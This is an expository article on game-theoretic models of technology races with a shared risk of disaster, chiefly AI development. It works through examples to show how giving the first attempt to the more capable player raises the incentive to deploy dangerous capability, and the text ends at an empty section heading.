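# Incentives to invest in capability in races where the more capable actor moves first

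## Technology races with a shared risk of disaster

In a technology race, two or more actors, usually states or companies, each try to gain a decisive advantage from a new technology before a rival does. In most races the worst outcome for a competitor is losing, but in some, an attempt to use the technology can also go wrong and hurt everyone, including the actor that made the attempt. Some of the physicists in the race for the first nuclear bomb thought it carried this risk, and much recent writing treats the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) the same way. Economists and political scientists study such races with small mathematical models, usually to find out how much danger rivals will accept to avoid losing.

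When both rivals deploy the technology at about the same time, one attempt must take effect first, and if it wins, the other may never matter. If the more powerful version goes first, each rival has an extra reason to choose power, beyond the help that power gives its attempt once under way. Working out how large that reason is requires some game theory and a careful definition of "moving first".

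### A small race

In game theory, a game has players, options for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that represents how good or bad an outcome is for that player. When chance affects the outcome, the models assume that players care about their expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

In this example with invented numbers, two equally skilled laboratories, A and B, each decide whether to build a machine carefully or hastily. A careful build never causes a disaster. A hasty build is quicker, but if it finishes first, it has a one-in-five chance of causing a disaster that harms both laboratories. If only one laboratory hurries, it finishes first. Otherwise, each is equally likely to finish first. If there is a disaster, both laboratories get −1. If there isn't, the winner gets 0 and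 the loser gets −0.6.

When both are careful, each has an even chance of 0 or −0.6, which averages to −0.3. When A hurries and B does not, both get −1 from a disaster a fifth of the time. Otherwise A gets 0 and B gets −0.6, so A averages −0.2 and B averages −0.68. When both hurry, the chance of disaster is the same, and otherwise each has an even chance of 0 or −0.6, so each averages −0.44.

| | B careful | B hasty |
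|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | A −0.30, B −0.30 | A −0.68, B −0.20 |
| **A hasty** | A −0.20, B −0.68 | A −0.44, B −0.44 |

The choice is simultaneous, meaning that each laboratory chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if they choose at different times. A best response is the option with the highest expected payoff against a given choice by the rival. If B takes care, A's best response is to hurry, which gives an expected payoff of −0.20 rather than −0.30. If B hurries, A's best response is still to hurry, which gives −0.44 rather than −0.68. The same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every player is making a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing course alone. The only Nash equilibrium here is for both laboratories to hurry, though both would do better if both took care.

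If the penalty for losing falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and nothing else changes, mutual care becomes an equilibrium, because two careful laboratories get −0.15 each and one that switched to haste would get −0.20. Mutual haste is still an equilibrium, because a laboratory that turned careful against a hasty rival would go from −0.32 to −0.44. Many games have several equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium alone does not determine which one the players will reach.

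Teams don't have to solve equations to reach an equilibrium. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) suggest in *Racing to the Precipice* that teams could reach one by small steps. Each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts, and keeps cutting until further cuts no longer benefit it. The example of the two laboratories is a simplified version of the paper's model of AI development.

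### What losing costs

The example and all the races below use the same payoff scale. Winning is worth 0, losing to the rival is worth −e, and a disaster is worth −1 to every player, where e is the level of enmity, between 0 and 1. Armstrong and colleagues add 1 to each payoff, so success is worth 1, a rival's success is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0. Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change how players rank their options, so both versions lead to the same behavior.

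The enmity parameter e measures only how bad losing is compared with a disaster. Hatred can raise e, but losing can also be very bad for a player that bears its rival no ill will. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries deciding whether to race or pause, uses a nearly identical scale, with 1 for a safe win and 1 − W for a safe loss, where W is simply the size of the winner's advantage.

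Keeping e below 1 means assuming that every player would rather see its rival win than see a disaster. This is easy to believe of companies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives two reasons why a firm might have this preference: the advantage of being first may not be especially strong, and a disaster may threaten the wider economy the firm depends on. The assumption is less obvious for enemies at war, and a participant in one famous case addressed it almost directly.

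At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that the heat of a fission bomb could set off a runaway fusion reaction in the atmosphere (Wiescher and Langanke 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) places the meeting in July and lists Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski among those present. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". That preference corresponds to e below 1, even with Nazi Germany as the rival. Yet according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer went ahead because they worried that German scientists were working on their own bomb.

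A player who considers disaster worse than defeat may still accept a high risk of disaster. Suppose a player is certain to lose unless it makes an attempt, which will either win or, with probability d, end in disaster. If winning is worth 0, disaster −1 and defeat −e, then trying is worth −d and holding back is worth −e, so the player tries whenever d is smaller than e. A player with e at 0.9 would accept an 89 percent chance of disaster. Assuming that disaster is worse than defeat therefore rules out only players who would choose certain disaster over defeat. Armstrong and colleagues mention such players, whose enmity (e) is above 1, but leave them aside.

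The 1942 episode is weak evidence about races in general, because Compton's remark is a later recollection and the danger was not real. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three of the project's scientists found a self-sustaining reaction unlikely at any temperature. The episode does show that people in a race can rank the outcomes in the same order as in the models and still continue.

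The scale also records only harm to the players. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms for which a disaster means only the permanent end of both firms' profits. They point out that firms that also cared about society's losses would find restraint easier to sustain.

### Performance against safety

The choice between careful and hasty is a crude version of a trade-off between performance and safety. Deploying a more powerful version of a technology improves a player's odds of winning but raises the risk of a disaster. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) model states that face this trade-off when they deploy a dangerous new military technology. One plausible reason for the trade-off is that developers have usually had the least time to test their most advanced version. Another is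 that precautions take effort that could have gone into speed, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* assumes in its model of a race.

Armstrong and colleagues model the tradeoff between safety and speed. Each of n teams has a skill at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

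Now suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, its own included, and that all the teams have settled on the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of finishing first rises by about ε/μ. Finishing first is worth s to it and letting another team finish first is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se, and the expected gain from the cut is εse/μ. Against this stands the added chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have finished first anyway. It would have done so one time in n, so the loss is ε/n. Gain and loss balance at

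s = μ/(en),

and this is the equilibrium safety level as long as it comes out below 1. If it does not, every team chooses total safety.

With two teams and μ = 1, the chance of a disaster is one half when e is 1, one third when e is 0.75, and zero when e is 0.5 or less. A larger μ, meaning that skill counts for more and corner-cutting for less, also lowers the risk. The formula depends on the choice of distribution and is not a forecast, but the same reasoning recurs in most models of this kind. A player compares how much a small gain in performance raises its chance of winning, weighted by e, with how much it raises the chance of disaster.

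In some models, as here, the player chooses safety. In others, it chooses how powerful a version of the technology to deploy (its capability level). In those models, the player's understanding of the technology, or knowledge level, limits which capability levels it can choose and makes any given capability level safer. A player that knows a lot can deploy a modest version at little risk or its best version at a larger risk, but a player that knows less may run a serious risk even with the modest version, because that is already the most powerful version it can deploy.

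### Three senses of "moving first"

In chess, moving first means choosing first, and the other player sees that choice before responding. Races can also work this way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms observe each other's capability and can speed up or pause in response. When players choose simultaneously, neither can respond this way because there is no earlier choice to see.

Business writers generally use "first-mover advantage" to refer to finishing development first. The economics of patent races is also about finishing first, as is *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the top-scoring team completes its AI before the others and no other team's project matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits a 2016 version of that model with showing how the value of finishing first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

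A player can also be first in the sense that its attempt reaches an outcome before its rival's does. Suppose two players each choose a capability level without seeing the other's choice. Under the first-shot rule, the player with the higher level always gets the first shot, which is the right to try first, and a fair coin settles ties. If that attempt wins or causes a disaster, the race ends before the other player gets a turn. If it stalls, meaning that it does neither, the other player tries. "First" here describes whose result takes precedence, which need not match chronological order.

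An actor can be first in one of these three senses without being first in the others. Suppose one state finishes a working weapon in January and holds it back, and its rival finishes a stronger one in June. In July, each state fields the best weapon it has without knowing what the other will do. The January state finished first, neither state chose first, and the June state, with the stronger weapon, has the first shot. The incentives examined from here on come from having the first shot, so "first" does not imply a head start in the laboratory or a public commitment unless the text mentions one.

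The first-shot rule comes from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe on races between states. The paper is still a preliminary draft, and there seems to be no journal version. Its public abstract, on the website of the research organization GovAI, presents it as a study of when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimize its risks. Fudenberg and Koh similarly describe the paper as modeling a dynamic race in which waiting allows further learning. The abstract does not mention the order of attempts, and its main findings concern states that have fallen behind and the side effects of making technology safer.

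The rule that the more capable player moves first is a working part of a model built for other purposes, and a modeler could easily have chosen a different rule. For example, a coin toss could always decide the order, whichever versions the players chose. The players would still have reasons to choose a powerful version, but moving first would no longer be one of them.

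## How the first-shot rule settles a contest

A race under the first-shot rule runs in periods. At the start of each period, the players know each other's knowledge level and simultaneously choose their capability levels. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, knowledge runs from level 1 to level 3, and a player can choose any capability level from 0 (not deploying) up to its knowledge level, so a player at knowledge level 2 can choose 0, 1 or 2.

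The attempt by the player with the higher capability level then takes effect first, with a coin toss deciding the order if the levels are equal. If both attempts stall, the period ends without a result. Each player then has some chance of moving up a knowledge level, and both choose again.

An attempt is a large undertaking that includes designing and building a version of the technology and then trying to gain an advantage with it. In one example from the paper, a state mass-produces a swarm of autonomous drones and threatens a rival with them. The state wins if the threat gives it a decisive advantage. The attempt stalls if the drones have a design flaw, the rival has a good defense, or the state's leaders have underestimated the rival's resolve. The attempt could also end in disaster, such as an unintended nuclear war.

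In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, moving "first" means only that the player with the more powerful technology, by winning, removes the rival's chance to cause a disaster. This is plausible if the winner can shut down the rival's program in time. It is less plausible if the weaker technology can do its damage at any time, regardless of who is ahead, as when a pathogen escapes from a laboratory. The paper suggests, but does not prove, that dropping this assumption should not change its results qualitatively, because a win would still prevent disasters in later periods.

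### The chances in one period

Once a player's attempt takes effect, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d or stalls with probability s, where w + d + s = 1. If player i goes first and player j second, the period can end in four ways.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| i wins | wᵢ |
| j wins | sᵢwⱼ |
| Disaster | dᵢ + sᵢdⱼ |
| The race continues | sᵢsⱼ |

Player j's attempt counts only when i's attempt stalls, so sᵢ multiplies each of j's chances. Player i's chances of winning and of causing a disaster don't depend on j. The table also assumes that a stall by i reveals nothing about how j will do. If both players relied on the same flawed idea, a stall by i would make a stall by j more likely, and j's chances would need adjusting.

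In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the chance of a stall depends only on the capability level and falls as that level rises. The chance of a disaster depends on how far the capability level is below the player's knowledge level. A player that deploys the most powerful version it can build runs the "full" risk, while one that stays a level below its limit runs a smaller, "partial" risk. The chance of winning is whatever probability remains. These rules apply to players at knowledge levels 1 and 2. A player at level 3 has mastered the technology, so its attempts always win if they take effect.

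In an illustrative example, two players at knowledge level 2 each choose either low capability (level 1) or high capability (level 2). The two stall chances and the disaster chance for low capability come from charts in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The charts vary the disaster chance for high capability, and the example uses 0.30, which is within their range.

| | Win (w) | Disaster (d) | Stall (s) |
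|---|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| **High capability** | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Moving from low to high capability cuts the chance of a stall by 0.45, and raises the chance of winning by 0.20 and the chance of disaster by 0.25. The paper requires the drop in stalls to be larger than the rise in disasters, since otherwise a more capable version would be no more likely to win and nobody would have a reason to choose it.

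Putting these numbers into the four formulas gives the chances for a whole period.

| Choices | First to go wins | Second to go wins | Disaster | Race continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both low** | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| **One high, one low** | 0.65 (high) | 0.0225 (low) | 0.3025 | 0.025 |
| **Both high** | 0.65 | 0.0325 | 0.315 | 0.0025 |

In the mixed case, for instance, the high player goes first and causes a disaster with probability 0.30. It stalls with probability 0.05, and the low player then causes a disaster with probability 0.05, which adds 0.0025 to the total probability of disaster. The low player's attempt would win 45 percent of the time if it took effect, but it takes effect so rarely that the low player wins only about 2 percent of contests.

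In the disaster column, the risk rises from 0.075 to 0.3025 when one player switches from low to high capability, but by only another 0.0125 when the other player follows. The second switch adds little because a high-capability attempt nearly always ends the race one way or the other, so whatever comes after it hardly affects the risk.

This depends on the attempts taking effect one after the other. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a related race for advanced AI in which nobody has a first shot. Each player that does research may cause a harmful failure, independently of the other, so both can cause one in the same period. If both reach the final breakthrough together, each has an even chance of winning. If disasters in the running example were independent in this way, so that both attempts always took effect, the chance of at least one disaster would be 0.0975 with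 two low-capability players, 0.335 with one of each, and 0.51 with two high-capability players. The second switch to high capability would then add 0.175 to the risk, fourteen times as much as it does when a win or a disaster stops the other attempt.

Fudenberg and Koh use a third arrangement, in which the danger depends on how far the more capable firm has moved past a safety threshold that advances at a fixed rate. The less capable firm adds nothing to the danger, however close behind it is. The running example gives nearly the same result when at least one player chooses high capability, but there the reason is that the weaker attempt, though dangerous in itself, rarely happens.

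### If nobody wins at first

One period doesn't give the full risk of a race, because a period can end in two stalls. Suppose that both players make the same choice in every period until the race ends, and that neither learns anything along the way. Let R be the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster. A disaster happens in the first period with probability d + sd. With probability s² both players stall, and they are then back where they started, facing the same risk R. So

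R = d + sd + s²R, which gives R = (d + sd)/(1 − s²).

Over the whole race, the risk is 0.10 when both players always choose low capability and about 0.316 when both always choose high, compared with 0.075 and 0.315 over a single period. The risk for low capability grows more because a quarter of the periods with two low players leave the race unsettled, and each new period adds risk. High capability is therefore about four times as dangerous as low capability over one period, but only about three times as dangerous over the whole race.

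The formula simplifies to d/(1 − s), which is the same as d/(w + d). Stalls only delay the end, so the eventual risk is the share of decisive attempts that are disasters. For low capability, this is 0.05 out of 0.50, or one in ten. Who goes first doesn't affect this risk when both players have the same chances, because every attempt is then identical.

Learning would lower the risk for patient players. In the charts that supply most of the example's numbers, each player has a 25 percent chance of moving up a level after every period. A player at level 3 can win safely, so a race between two low players ends safely if either reaches that level. Including learning lowers their eventual risk from 0.10 to about 0.087. It changes the risk for two high players very little, because their race is nearly always over before either has time to learn.

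### When the order adds risk

The order does affect who wins when the players' chances differ. In Cut the Knot's puzzle *Fair Duel*, Smith and Brown take turns firing until one of them hits. Smith fires first and hits with probability 0.4. If Brown hits with probability 2/3, each wins half the time, because the first shot exactly makes up for Smith's worse aim. If Brown fired first instead, Brown would win five times out of six. The first-shot rule works like this second version, because the player with the stronger attempt also goes first.

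The duel has no disasters, so changing the order only moves victories from one duelist to the other. In a technology race, changing the order can also turn victories into disasters. If i goes first, the chance of a disaster in that period is dᵢ + sᵢdⱼ. If j goes first, it is dⱼ + sⱼdᵢ. Subtracting the second expression from the first, and using the fact that 1 − s equals w + d, gives

dᵢwⱼ − dⱼwᵢ.

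Letting i go first instead of j changes the risk of disaster by dᵢwⱼ − dⱼwᵢ. The first term is the probability that i's attempt would be a disaster and j's would be a win, in which case letting i go first allows a disaster that j's win would have prevented. The second is the probability of the reverse, in which case letting i go first prevents a disaster. In all other combinations, the order doesn't affect whether a disaster happens.

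In the mixed case of the running example, putting the high player first raises the risk by 0.30 × 0.45 − 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.1025. The full set of outcomes shows why.

| | High player wins | Low player wins | Disaster | Race continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High player goes first** | 0.65 | 0.0225 | 0.3025 | 0.025 |
| **Low player goes first** | 0.325 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.025 |

The race is equally likely to remain unsettled in either order. When the high player goes first instead of the low player, the high player's chance of winning rises by 0.325, the low player's falls by 0.4275, and the chance of disaster rises by the difference, 0.1025. If the players repeat these choices until the race ends, the eventual risk of disaster is about 0.31 with the high player first and about 0.21 with the low player first. About a third of the danger in the mixed race therefore comes from the order in which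 the attempts take effect, with the technology and the choices unchanged.

In general, the formula gives a lower risk when the player with the lower ratio of disaster risk to chance of winning (d/w) goes first. In the example, this ratio is about 0.11 for low capability and 0.46 for high capability, so the first-shot rule produces the more dangerous order.

This test closely resembles the solution to an engineering problem. Suppose a machine works only if all its parts work, testing each part has a cost, and an inspector can stop at the first broken part. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews work on such problems, including the long-known solution to this one, which is to test the parts in order of cost divided by the chance of being broken, starting with the lowest. If d replaces the cost and w + d replaces the chance that a part is broken, the expected cost of testing two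 parts equals the disaster risk of two attempts. Ranking players by d/(w + d) gives the same order as ranking them by d/w. The solution works for any number of parts, so ranking by d/w finds the safest order for any number of players.

The proof needs only one step, swapping any two neighbors in the sequence, as *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) does for a search for a single faulty part. The swap changes nothing for the parts before or after the pair, so only the pair's cost matters. If two neighbors are in the wrong order, swapping them lowers the total cost, so the best sequence is the one with no such pair.

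The first-shot rule doesn't always produce the more dangerous order. Suppose the high-capability stall chance stays at 0.05, but the technology becomes safer, so that some of the high player's disasters turn into wins. Once its disaster chance falls below 0.095, the high player has the smaller d/w, even though its attempt is still almost twice as likely to cause a disaster as the low player's. Letting it go first then reduces the risk, because its wins prevent more disasters than its attempt adds. Whether the rule makes a given mixed race more dangerous therefore depends on how steeply risk rises with capability.

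### A leader can give up the first shot

So far the players have had equal knowledge, and the one that chose the higher capability level has gone first purely because of that choice. The same rule applies when their knowledge differs, so a leader gets the first shot only if it chooses a higher level than the laggard.

Suppose one player is at knowledge level 2 and the other is at level 1. The laggard can compete only by deploying at level 1. This deployment is as capable as the leader's low option, so it stalls with the same probability, 0.50. But it is the most powerful version the laggard can build, so it also carries the full disaster risk of 0.30. This leaves a 0.20 chance of winning. The leader's low option is much safer because it uses a more sophisticated design. If the laggard deploys, the leader's three options lead to these chances for the period.

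| Leader's choice | Who goes first | Leader wins | Laggard wins | Disaster | Race continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Leader | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.315 | 0.025 |
| **Low** | Coin toss | 0.3375 | 0.15 | 0.2625 | 0.25 |
| **Not deploying** | Laggard | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

If the leader chooses low capability, a coin toss decides whether it or the laggard, which knows less, goes first. The chance of a disaster is 0.20 if the leader goes first and 0.325 if the laggard does. A rule that let the player with more knowledge go first would always produce the safer order here. Under the first-shot rule, the leader can guarantee that it goes first only by choosing high capability, and the chance of a disaster is then 0.315.

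If the leader does not deploy, only the laggard makes an attempt, and the risk for the period is 0.30. The risk would be lower if the leader deployed its low-capability version, because the leader would sometimes win and stop the laggard in time. A leader's caution can thus make a single period more dangerous, although half the time the race continues and the leader has another chance to learn.

Even a leader with full mastery doesn't necessarily move first. If a leader at knowledge level 3 chooses capability level 1 and a laggard at knowledge level 2 chooses capability level 2, the laggard moves first, even though the leader's attempt cannot fail. The laggard wins with probability 0.65 and causes a disaster with probability 0.30, so the leader wins with probability 0.05. By choosing capability level 3 instead, the leader would win for certain without adding any risk of disaster, because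 none of its versions can cause one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* accordingly finds no equilibrium in which a leader with full mastery chooses a capability level at or below the laggard's.

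## What the rule adds to the incentive to choose high capability

A player that raises its capability level above its rival's makes a stronger attempt and, under the first-shot rule, makes it first. The value of the first shot is the player's expected payoff from going first minus its expected payoff from going second, with both capability levels held fixed.

### The cases in which order matters

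Suppose each attempt would end in a win, a disaster or a stall if it took effect. Two attempts can combine in nine ways, and in six of them the order makes no difference to player i. If one attempt would stall, the other settles the period whether it comes first or second, and if both would stall, the race continues. If both would be disasters, a disaster happens either way. The order can matter to player i only in the other three combinations, where both attempts would be wins or one would be a win and the other a disaster.

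| i's attempt would be | j's attempt would be | i's payoff going first | i's payoff going second | Gain from going first | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A win | A win | 0 | −e | e | wᵢwⱼ |
| A win | A disaster | 0 | −1 | 1 | wᵢdⱼ |
| A disaster | A win | −1 | −e | −(1 − e) | dᵢwⱼ |

Multiplying each gain by its probability and adding the results gives the value of the first shot to player i:

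e wᵢwⱼ + wᵢdⱼ − (1 − e) dᵢwⱼ.

The contest term, e wᵢwⱼ, covers the cases in which both attempts would win, so going first turns defeat into victory for i. The forestalling term, wᵢdⱼ, covers those in which i wins before j can cause a disaster. The backfire term, (1 − e) dᵢwⱼ, counts against going first because it covers those in which i causes a disaster where j would have won, and a disaster is worse for i than defeat by 1 − e. The continuation value, what a player expects from later periods, doesn't appear because the chance that both attempts stall is the same in either order.

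With enmity (e) at 0.6, the running example gives these values.

| | Contest | Forestalling | Backfire | Value of the first shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low against low** | 0.1215 | 0.0225 | −0.0090 | 0.1350 |
| **High against low** | 0.1755 | 0.0325 | −0.0540 | 0.1540 |
| **Low against high** | 0.1755 | 0.1350 | −0.0130 | 0.2975 |
| **High against high** | 0.2535 | 0.1950 | −0.0780 | 0.3705 |

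Moving first is worth more against a high-capability rival, because that rival rarely stalls and so rarely leaves anything for the player that moves second. When one player has high capability and the other has low capability, the low-capability player would gain almost twice as much from moving first as the high-capability player does, but the rule gives the first move to the high-capability player.

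The contest term is the largest in every row. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the incentive to race differently, in a model of three AI companies that share the risk of a catastrophe. Each company speeds up partly to improve its odds of a commercial prize and partly because it bears only some of the danger that its speed adds. If racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common limit on speed. That figure depends on removing the contest first. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, and for only 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent. So the contest isn't always the main motive. In the running example, too, its lead over forestalling shrinks as the rival becomes more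 dangerous. Forestalling can outweigh the contest for a leader whose rival is a reckless laggard.

### When the cost of disaster cancels out

If the two players have the same chances, the formula reduces to

e w(w + d).

The order of two identical attempts doesn't change the risk of disaster. Going first only reduces a player's chance of losing, from w to sw, a difference of w(w + d). Each defeat avoided is worth e.

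Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, bases its argument on this kind of cancellation. In the paper's model, two rivals are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a human can, and whichever deploys first ends the race. The deployed system works with probability π and otherwise causes a catastrophe in which each player loses D. A player's expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is therefore the same whether it or its rival deploys, so the loss cancels when the player compares the two options. Tan concludes that making the catastrophe worse will not deter either player from deploying.

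The cost of a disaster cancels out in Tan's comparison because the rival deploys something equally dangerous if the player holds back. This is correct for the order of moves, but the cost can still influence other choices in a race. Under the first-shot rule, a player chooses how dangerous its own attempt will be. Moving to high capability adds disasters that would not otherwise have happened, and their cost counts against the move.

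The cancellation also fails if a player thinks its own attempt is safer than its rival's. Tan calls this extra reason to go first a "saviour premium", equal to D times the difference between the two chances of success. If neither attempt can stall, this difference is exactly how much the risk of disaster falls when the safer player goes first. Both rivals can believe they are the safer one, although at most one can be right.

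Tan cites the heads of three AI companies as evidence that people reason this way. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for being at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to competitors' badly aligned systems. Both arguments fit the forestalling term reasonably well. Sam Altman of OpenAI, in Tan's account, presents American-led AGI as the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. That is mainly a claim about how bad it would be for the wrong side to win, so it belongs with enmity.

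### When going first is a burden

The value of the first shot is negative if the backfire term exceeds the other two together. Dividing through by wᵢwⱼ turns this into a condition on the ratio of disaster risk to chance of winning:

dᵢ/wᵢ > (e + dⱼ/wⱼ)/(1 − e).

With e at 0.6 and a low-capability rival, the right-hand side is about 1.78, so a player would prefer to go second only if it were nearly twice as likely to cause a disaster as to win. In the example for players at knowledge level 2, the ratio is only 0.46 for high capability and lower still for low capability.

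The laggard at knowledge level 1 does come close, with a ratio of 1.5. If the leader also chooses capability level 1, winning the coin toss is worth only 0.01 to the laggard. If e were 0.5, winning the toss would leave it 0.0125 worse off, so it would rather let the leader's safer version try to win first.

Enmity sets the balance between these motives. As e approaches 1, the backfire term disappears, and a player always wants to go first because losing to its rival is as bad for it as a disaster. As e approaches 0, the contest term disappears, so the player cares only about avoiding a disaster and prefers whichever order is safer.

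In any contest, at least one player gains from shooting first, because the two players' values of going first add up to e(2wᵢwⱼ + dᵢwⱼ + wᵢdⱼ), which is never negative. If the players are identical, both gain.

### The same race under two rules

Under the random-order rule, a fair coin always decides whose attempt takes effect first. Comparing this rule with the first-shot rule shows how much of the incentive to choose high capability comes from the order of attempts. The calculation needs a continuation value. The example uses −0.3, the expected payoff for each of two players with full mastery, since each would have an even chance of winning safely.

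If both players choose low capability, each loses to the other with probability 0.3375, a disaster happens with probability 0.075, and the race continues with probability 0.25. Each player's expected payoff is therefore

−(0.6 × 0.3375) − 0.075 − (0.3 × 0.25) = −0.3525.

The same calculation for the other combinations gives the following payoffs to one player.

| | Low against low | High against low | Low against high | High against high |
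|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First-shot rule** | −0.3525 | −0.3235 | −0.7000 | −0.5205 |
| **Random-order rule** | −0.3525 | −0.4005 | −0.5513 | −0.5205 |

Under the first-shot rule, high capability is a player's best response whether the rival chooses low or high. Against a low-capability rival, high capability gives a payoff of −0.3235 and low capability gives −0.3525. Against a high-capability rival, the payoffs are −0.5205 and −0.7000. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose high capability, even though both would be better off if both chose low.

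When both players choose low capability under the random-order rule, a player that switches to high lowers its payoff from −0.3525 to −0.4005, so both choosing low is an equilibrium. Both choosing high is also an equilibrium, because a player that switched to low would drop from −0.5205 to −0.5513. The option of not deploying doesn't change the result under either rule. It is worse than deploying at either capability level if the rival deploys, and worse than deploying at low capability if the rival doesn't.

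The players' chances of winning, causing a disaster or stalling are the same under both rules, and so are the payoffs for each outcome. The rules differ only in who goes first when the players choose different capability levels. If a player switches to high capability while its rival stays low, its chance of going first rises from one half to certainty. This adds half the value of going first, or 0.077, which turns a loss of 0.048 from switching into a gain of 0.029.

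When a coin decides the order, a stronger attempt lowers the player's expected payoff by 0.048 on net. The player loses the race less often, because the stronger attempt often succeeds before the rival's or stalls less often when its turn comes, and this adds about 0.061. The race is also left unsettled less often, which adds another 0.068 because any further period has a negative expected payoff. High capability brings both gains even without a guarantee of moving first, but they are smaller than the loss from the higher risk of disaster, which rises from 0.075 to about 0.251 and lowers the payoff by 0.176.

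Over the whole period, the risk of disaster is 0.315 in the only equilibrium under the first-shot rule, while the random-order rule also has an equilibrium with a risk of 0.075. Players under the random-order rule might still both choose high capability because each expects the other to. The incentive to do so is fairly weak, though, because a player does better with low capability if it thinks there is more than about a 39 percent chance that its rival will also choose low.

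When there are multiple equilibria, *Safety Not Guaranteed* studies the one with the lowest overall risk of disaster, so its results describe the best case. In its numerical computations, the gap between the safest and the most dangerous equilibrium is widest when the temptation to trade safety for performance is moderate, because players then hold back only if they expect their rival to do the same.

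### How far the example can bend

The rule's effect depends on the continuation value, which is an assumption. Under the first-shot rule, a player gains by switching alone to high capability whenever the continuation value is below about −0.17. Under the random-order rule, the player gains only if it is below about −0.51. Between these values, the first-shot rule removes the equilibrium in which both players choose low. If each player has a 25 percent chance of learning after a stall, the continuation value is about −0.33 for two players who will keep choosing low and −0.42 for two who will keep choosing high, both of which are within that range.

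Enmity has a larger effect. If the continuation value stays at −e/2, which is what two masters of the technology would expect, mutual low capability stops being an equilibrium once e passes 0.53 under the first-shot rule and 0.82 under the random-order rule. The choice of rule therefore affects whether the players can hold back only when e is between 0.53 and 0.82.

These thresholds also quantify the objection to Tan's conclusion. In the example, winning is better than losing by 0.6, and losing is better than a disaster by 0.4. If disasters became bad enough to raise the gap between losing and a disaster to about 0.53, with the other gap unchanged, the low equilibrium would return even under the first-shot rule. As Tan's cancellation implies, the value of the first shot between identical players would be unchanged on that scale, but the worse disaster would still deter players from the more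 dangerous version.

### Coordination or temptation

Under the random-order rule, the players' problem is to coordinate, since each is content with low capability if the other chooses it too, whereas under the first-shot rule each is tempted to choose high capability even when certain that the other has chosen low. The same contrast appears in models without an order of attempts. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low, racing and restraint are both equilibria when it is intermediate, and restraint is the only equilibrium when it is high. A companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Racing to Ruin*, assumes that firms can't restart development once they stop. When the risk is high relative to the profit from further progress, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival does.

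*Racing to Ruin* opens with two remarks from January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These remarks fit both kinds of problem, because a player under the first-shot rule would also prefer mutual restraint (a payoff of −0.3525) to mutual haste (−0.5205). It would sign a binding agreement, but wouldn't keep to low capability without one. Amodei's worry about enforcement matters more in that case, because trusting the other side to hold back isn't enough.

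*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) tries to show that the problem is less one of temptation and more one of coordination. It starts with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing, and 0 for restraint against a racing rival, so racing is always the better choice. It then lowers mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers, and racing alone to 3 because a lone racer may not gain the dominance it hopes for. A player with a restrained rival now has no reason to race. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, and only the cut from 4 to 3 changes their ranking. Replacing the first-shot rule with a coin toss has the same effect in the running example, since it lowers the payoff to choosing high capability alone.

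Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider the objection that if a rival is racing anyway, joining in adds little to the danger that already exists. The running example supports this, since a second high-capability player adds only 0.0125 to the risk of disaster. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that one side's racing makes the other's more likely. Under the random-order rule, the uncertainty is a good reason for restraint, because low capability is the best response to a rival that is likely enough to choose it. Under the first-shot rule, with these numbers, the uncertainty makes no difference, because high capability is best whatever the rival does. And when both sides choose without seeing the other's choice, neither can provoke the other within the period.

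### If a win comes too late to prevent the rival's disaster

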